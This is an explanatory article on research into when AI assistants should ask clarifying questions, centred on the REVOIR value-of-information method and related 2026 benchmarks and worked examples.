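Tests from the second half of 2026 show that widely used assistants still tend to guess. In July, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, 2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode vague but harmless instructions for managing servers and software. Missing details mostly led the agents to guess rather than fail. In September, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reported that reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to think.

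In November, Dutta and colleagues published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both of which have newer successors. Without any hint that a request was ambiguous, the models usually answered in their first reply. On ambiguous factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation and GPT-5.4 made 0.81. The researchers then compared different instructions for GPT-5.4 on the same questions:

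| | No instruction | Told to ask about ambiguities | Prompt refined on past mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions (later ones count more) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask questions replaced one problem with another. The refined prompt came from a program that reviewed 600 earlier conversations for recurring mistakes. This prompt produced the most conversations with none of these problems, but most of its conversations still had at least one.

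Agents can do better when they are trained specifically to decide whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to base this decision on the value of the question. Its agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test. When the test also included clear instructions, the agent was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same month, shows how much can depend on asking questions. It adapts 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents were instructed to question a simulated client before they began, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given all the requirements in advance. The figures for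 GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. Among the nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra completed the most jobs (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%).

Sometimes the user can't supply the missing information. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., October 2026) tested eight leading models on tasks where the user didn't know all the requirements, but the agent could discover the missing ones by reading the project's files or running the program. The models' success rates were between 53 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 67 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. In one example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a feature that retries the payment. The user doesn't know that the first payment has usually gone through, so asking them wouldn't help. The agent has to read the payment records to avoid charging customers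 twice.

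## Language models that compute what a question is worth

Language models that ask questions often ask about things that don't matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on planning tasks, such as arranging rides for passengers, in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though the others sounded just as important. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of those that did not.

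An assistant could avoid pointless questions by calculating what each answer would be worth before asking. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which does this with an ordinary language model and no further training. The model supplies the inputs to the calculation, and a fixed rule determines whether the assistant asks.

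### A belief made of sentences

REVOIR represents each possible goal as a sentence. When a user asks who played Santa in "Miracle on 34th St", for example, the model proposes up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the scores to add up to 1. The goals θ and their weights w serve as the belief b. After each reply, the model revises the list and scores it again.

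Bayes' rule requires the probability of the user's words under each goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided taking this from the model because the probabilities it assigns to text often change with irrelevant details, such as typos or length.

The scores are a rough substitute. A score of 5 means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts a goal. If one goal scores 10 and the other four score 5 each, that goal gets a weight of only 10/30, or 0.33. Under Bayes' rule, each further reply that fitted this goal better than the others would raise its weight. Here the weight can stay at 0.33, because the model rescores the whole conversation from scratch each time.

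### Comparing asking with acting

To find out what acting now is worth, the model writes a response a based on the belief, then scores how well the response would serve each goal, G(a, θ). The immediate reward is

R(b) = Σ w G(a, θ) − C(a), summed over goals

where C(a) is the burden on the user of reading the response. If the response ends the task, the value of acting, V_act(b), is simply R(b).

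To value a question q, the model plays a user with each goal in turn and writes that user's reply. It updates the belief to b′, writes a new response and scores that:

V_ask(b) = Σ w [ V_act(b′) − C(reply) ] − C(q), summed over goals

The model does this for several candidate questions. The assistant asks the best one if V_ask is greater than V_act, and otherwise acts. With the two folders, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 9, so it asks.

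Setting aside the burden of asking, an answer can't in theory lower the expected reward, because the assistant could ignore it. But a language model that writes a new response after each reply might write a worse one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved that this risk shrinks as the model writes more drafts and keeps the best. If each draft has an 80% chance of being nearly optimal, the chance that three drafts all fall short is less than 1%. In their question-answering test, however, the model wrote only one draft, to save computation.

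### When the user can correct a mistake

Often a response does not end the task, because the user can object and the assistant can try again. REVOIR then adds the value of a second attempt:

V_act(b) = R(b) + P_cor Σ w [ R(b′) − C(correction) ], summed over goals

Here b′ is the belief after the correction, and P_cor is the probability that the user will make one. REVOIR estimates P_cor as 1 minus the largest weight in the belief.

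If the user in the folder example can hand back a wrong folder, the first attempt is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and P_cor is 0.4. After a correction, the assistant earns 10 minus 2 for the mix-up, or 8. Acting is therefore worth 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than the 9 from asking, so REVOIR fetches the blue folder without asking.

The estimate of P_cor is accurate here because a user who wants red will always object to blue. It is too high when one response suits several goals. If either folder would do, the user never objects, but REVOIR still sets the chance of a correction at 40%. It then calculates the value of acting as 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 13.2, which is more than the assistant could earn. Acting is still the right choice in this case, but the same error could stop the assistant from asking a useful question in others.

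Real corrections are also less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people acted as the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to fix it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator. Suppose that in the folder example, the second attempt earns nothing when a correction fails. Guessing then beats asking only if more than 95% of corrections lead to the right folder. If 57% did, guessing would be worth about 7.5.

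### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. GPT-4o mini simulated the users and scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Messages longer than a set number of words reduced the value of asking or acting.

The alternatives included a version of REVOIR that valued questions by information gain, and a rule that kept asking until the entropy of the belief was low enough. Another was ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to reason before each action. The results for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, were:

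| | Questions, when the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, when users can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
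| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| Answers without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Sees the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The scores are close together, since even a model that saw the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62. For this model, REVOIR's main advantage was that it needed less from the user. ReAct and REVOIR scored about the same with a similar number of questions, but when users could make corrections, REVOIR reached 0.569 with 2.7 questions and corrections, while ReAct needed 5.1 to reach 0.568.

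Sampling 20 ReAct responses gave the best score when the answer was final, but it used about 74,000 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation. REVOIR used between 11,000 and 22,000, and plain ReAct used 2,600. REVOIR was the best choice overall if each question counted for more than 0.008 points of score.

REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct with two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.4 mini. On GPT-5.4 mini, information gain and the entropy threshold scored close to REVOIR when the answer was final, but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

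More reasoning did not replace calculating what a question is worth. When GPT-5.4 mini used ReAct with its reasoning effort set above "low", it asked very few questions, and its scores improved little and unevenly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models spend the extra effort on writing a better answer rather than on checking whether they have understood what they were asked.

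In the test with the smallest model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it, and it did so at every word budget except the smallest. There, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. The total rose for every other method. Ordinary prompting can produce some of this adjustment, though. With every method except the one based on information gain, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it could expect corrections.

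When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film instead of asking which one the user meant. With some reasoning, its direct answers of this kind scored higher than any method that asked questions. The scoring did not penalize length, but a short list may well bother a user less than a question would. Like the pie crust, the list serves several goals at once, which isn't an option for an assistant that can fetch only one folder.

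### Two questions before breakfast

The second test used ADAPT, the simulated home in which an assistant makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences. REVOIR asked all its questions first and then carried out a plan. To value a plan, the model wrote it out, predicted the final state of the kitchen, and checked which of the likely preferences the result would satisfy. All the assistants used the same 70-billion-parameter model:

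| | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, with example users in its prompt | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| ReflectionDPO (fine-tuned) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| Teacher that sees the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The result for new users is the better measure of REVOIR with examples, because the examples in its prompt included the familiar users' preferences. With new users, REVOIR still leads the fine-tuned assistant by 13 percentage points and asks roughly a fifth as many questions.

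REVOIR's results depended heavily on how it represented its belief. In one version, each possible goal was a complete profile of a user, and the model kept six of them. In the other, which produced the results in the table, it kept 16 separate preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil", each with its own probability. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as simple prompting, while the version with separate preferences satisfied 49% to 52%. Both versions used the same rule for asking questions and asked roughly two.

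The rule for asking therefore can't explain the whole improvement. Some of it may come from writing down likely preferences before planning, which could help even an assistant that never asked. The experiment did not include such an assistant. But the assistant that asked before every action got far more answers than REVOIR with examples and still did worse, so using the answers well evidently matters a great deal.

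REVOIR also stopped early, after only about two questions. Each question lowered its estimated reward by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1, but it estimated that another answer would be worth almost nothing.

### Four folders

That estimate can be wrong because REVOIR calculates it as if the assistant will act right after the next answer. Suppose the next room has four folders: large blue, small blue, large red and small red. The user is equally likely to want any of them. Fetching the right one earns 10, fetching a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns 0. The assistant can ask about the color or the size, and each question lowers its reward by 1.

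Fetching a folder immediately is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so stopping is better. After one answer, two folders remain, and fetching either is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, the same as stopping. A single answer therefore adds nothing, and asking appears to be worth −1, so REVOIR stops and earns 0. An assistant that asked both questions would earn 10 − 2 = 8.

Looking only one question ahead lowered the reward by less than 1 with the mumbling user, but here it loses all the reward the assistant could have earned. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is myopic, and suggest developing efficient ways to look several steps ahead. The simplest way, considering a second question after each simulated reply, requires many more simulations. With five goals and five candidate questions, REVOIR simulates 25 replies, and the second question would add another 625.

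The shortcut is much older than language models. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) describes how designers of expert systems avoided the full calculation by assuming there would be only one more test. The paper's alternative method values a series of tests together, using the statistical properties of large samples. The method suits a doctor with many tests to choose from better than an assistant with two questions.

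Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, explain why choosing one observation at a time has no general performance guarantee. It may take several observations to justify a different action, so a later observation can help more than an earlier one. If each new observation always helped less than the ones before it, choosing one at a time would achieve at least 63% of the best possible result.

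The ride-planning task of Tang and colleagues contains a realistic case in which a hidden rule limits each passenger's ride to 25 minutes. Given only the records, the best plan is the same with or without the rule. Given the other hidden facts as well, even the safest plan made without knowing whether the rule applies can be 14% worse than the best one. A planner that valued each fact separately at the start would therefore assign no value to asking about ride times.

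The wording of the question matters too. Radner and Stiglitz observed in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing, because it doesn't change the belief enough to affect the decision. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds that this is almost always so when the information takes the form least useful for the decision, but not under a more natural measure of the amount of information.

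In the folder example, "Is it the small blue one?" is a better first question for an assistant that looks only one step ahead. A quarter of the time the answer is yes and the assistant earns 10, so asking is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which beats stopping. If the answer is no, the same reasoning leads it to ask about another folder. The assistant earns 7.75 on average, almost as much as with the best plan. A single question about both color and size would avoid the problem. REVOIR's loss from looking only one step ahead therefore depends on which questions the language model proposes.

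### Battleship and higher stakes

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as REVOIR but allows only questions with a fixed set of answers. In one test, the assistant earned a reward of 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. A rule that asks until the model is 90% confident treats the two tasks alike, although an answer about the disease can be worth ten times as much. Across four tasks with different penalties for asking, the paper's method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

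*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on a cooperative version of Battleship. A captain has up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions to find four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. A partner who can see the board answers the questions.

The belief here is a weighted sample of possible boards. The language model turns each question into a short program, which computes the answer for every board in the sample. After the partner replies, boards that match the reply have their weights multiplied by 0.9 and the others by 0.1, to allow for mistakes. The captain picks the question with the highest information gain and asks it if

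0.95 × (chance of a hit after the answer) > (chance of a hit now)

where each chance is for the best available shot. Otherwise it shoots. Information gain suits this game because the captain has to find every ship, so most of what it learns about the board is useful.

The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time. The scores below combine the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found:

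| | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Calculated questions | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Calculated shots | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Both, and the rule for when to ask | 0.76 | 0.78 | – |

Better questions alone hardly helped the two weaker models, because they could not use the answers to choose better shots. Most of the improvement came from using the belief to choose where to shoot. A program that did this without asking any questions scored 0.614, about the same as the human players' 0.615. The rule for when to ask added only 0.02 or 0.03. With it, both models still used nearly all 15 questions, but spread them over the game instead of using them up at the start.

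Llama 4 Scout with the full method beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. In a version of Guess Who? with 100 characters and eight questions, choosing both the questions and the final guess by calculation raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Grand and colleagues point out that the method needs a way to generate possible worlds. That is easy for Battleship boards, but nobody can write a program that generates everything a user might want.

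### When the right goal is not on the list

Ma and colleagues also represent goals as sentences, but their system, GOOD, allows the goals to change. A user may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and later add "no dairy". REVOIR assumes that the goal is fixed.

When GOOD compares two sets of goals, a clear win adds two points to a set's wins α, a clear loss adds two to its losses β, and both counts start at 1. The estimated win rate is

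α / (α + β)

GOOD treats a set as settled when this rate is at least 0.85 and the estimate is precise enough. Three clear wins in a row are enough, because they give a rate of 7/8. The threshold is the same whatever the stakes, so GOOD requires no more evidence about a nut allergy than about a choice of frosting. People who rated a sample of the results broadly agreed with the language model that scored GOOD's tests. The correlation was 0.99 for the final shopping carts and 0.85 for the household robot's actions.

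Both systems depend on the language model to propose the right goal, which was the main difficulty in GOOD's multiple-choice test. In REVOIR, a missing goal also affects whether the assistant asks a question. Suppose all the goals on its list are reasons to want the blue folder. Every simulated user then answers "blue", so the question appears to be worth nothing. The assistant fetches blue without asking and earns 2 on average instead of 9.

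A varied list is much safer, even if incomplete. If the list contains blue and red but the user wants green, the assistant still asks about the color and can add green when the user answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instruct the model to propose interpretations that lead to different answers and to merge any that don't. The weights also matter. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) finds that language model agents make more appropriate decisions when they start from well-calibrated probabilities.

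### Simulated users and real ones

REVOIR predicts replies with its own model of the user. In the question-answering test, that model differed from the simulated user. To widen the difference, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated user reply 20% of the time with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's predictions did not account for these replies. With both Llama models, it still scored highest when its answer was final. When users could correct its answer, it scored highest with the larger model, and with the smaller one it came within 0.004 of the information-gain version while asking about half as many questions.

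Further tests with the smaller model raised the share of unhelpful replies to as much as 90%. The scores of REVOIR and the information-gain version held up, while those of ReAct clearly fell. This suggests that the first two methods are robust to unhelpful replies, but it also raises doubt about the source of REVOIR's advantage. REVOIR could ask up to ten questions, so it may have kept asking until it got a useful reply. Or perhaps much of its score came from listing possible meanings before answering, and little from the replies.

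Nine people also read logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In most of the other 10, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might accept such an answer without noticing the mistake, and an assistant that had skipped a question because it expected to be corrected would then get no correction.
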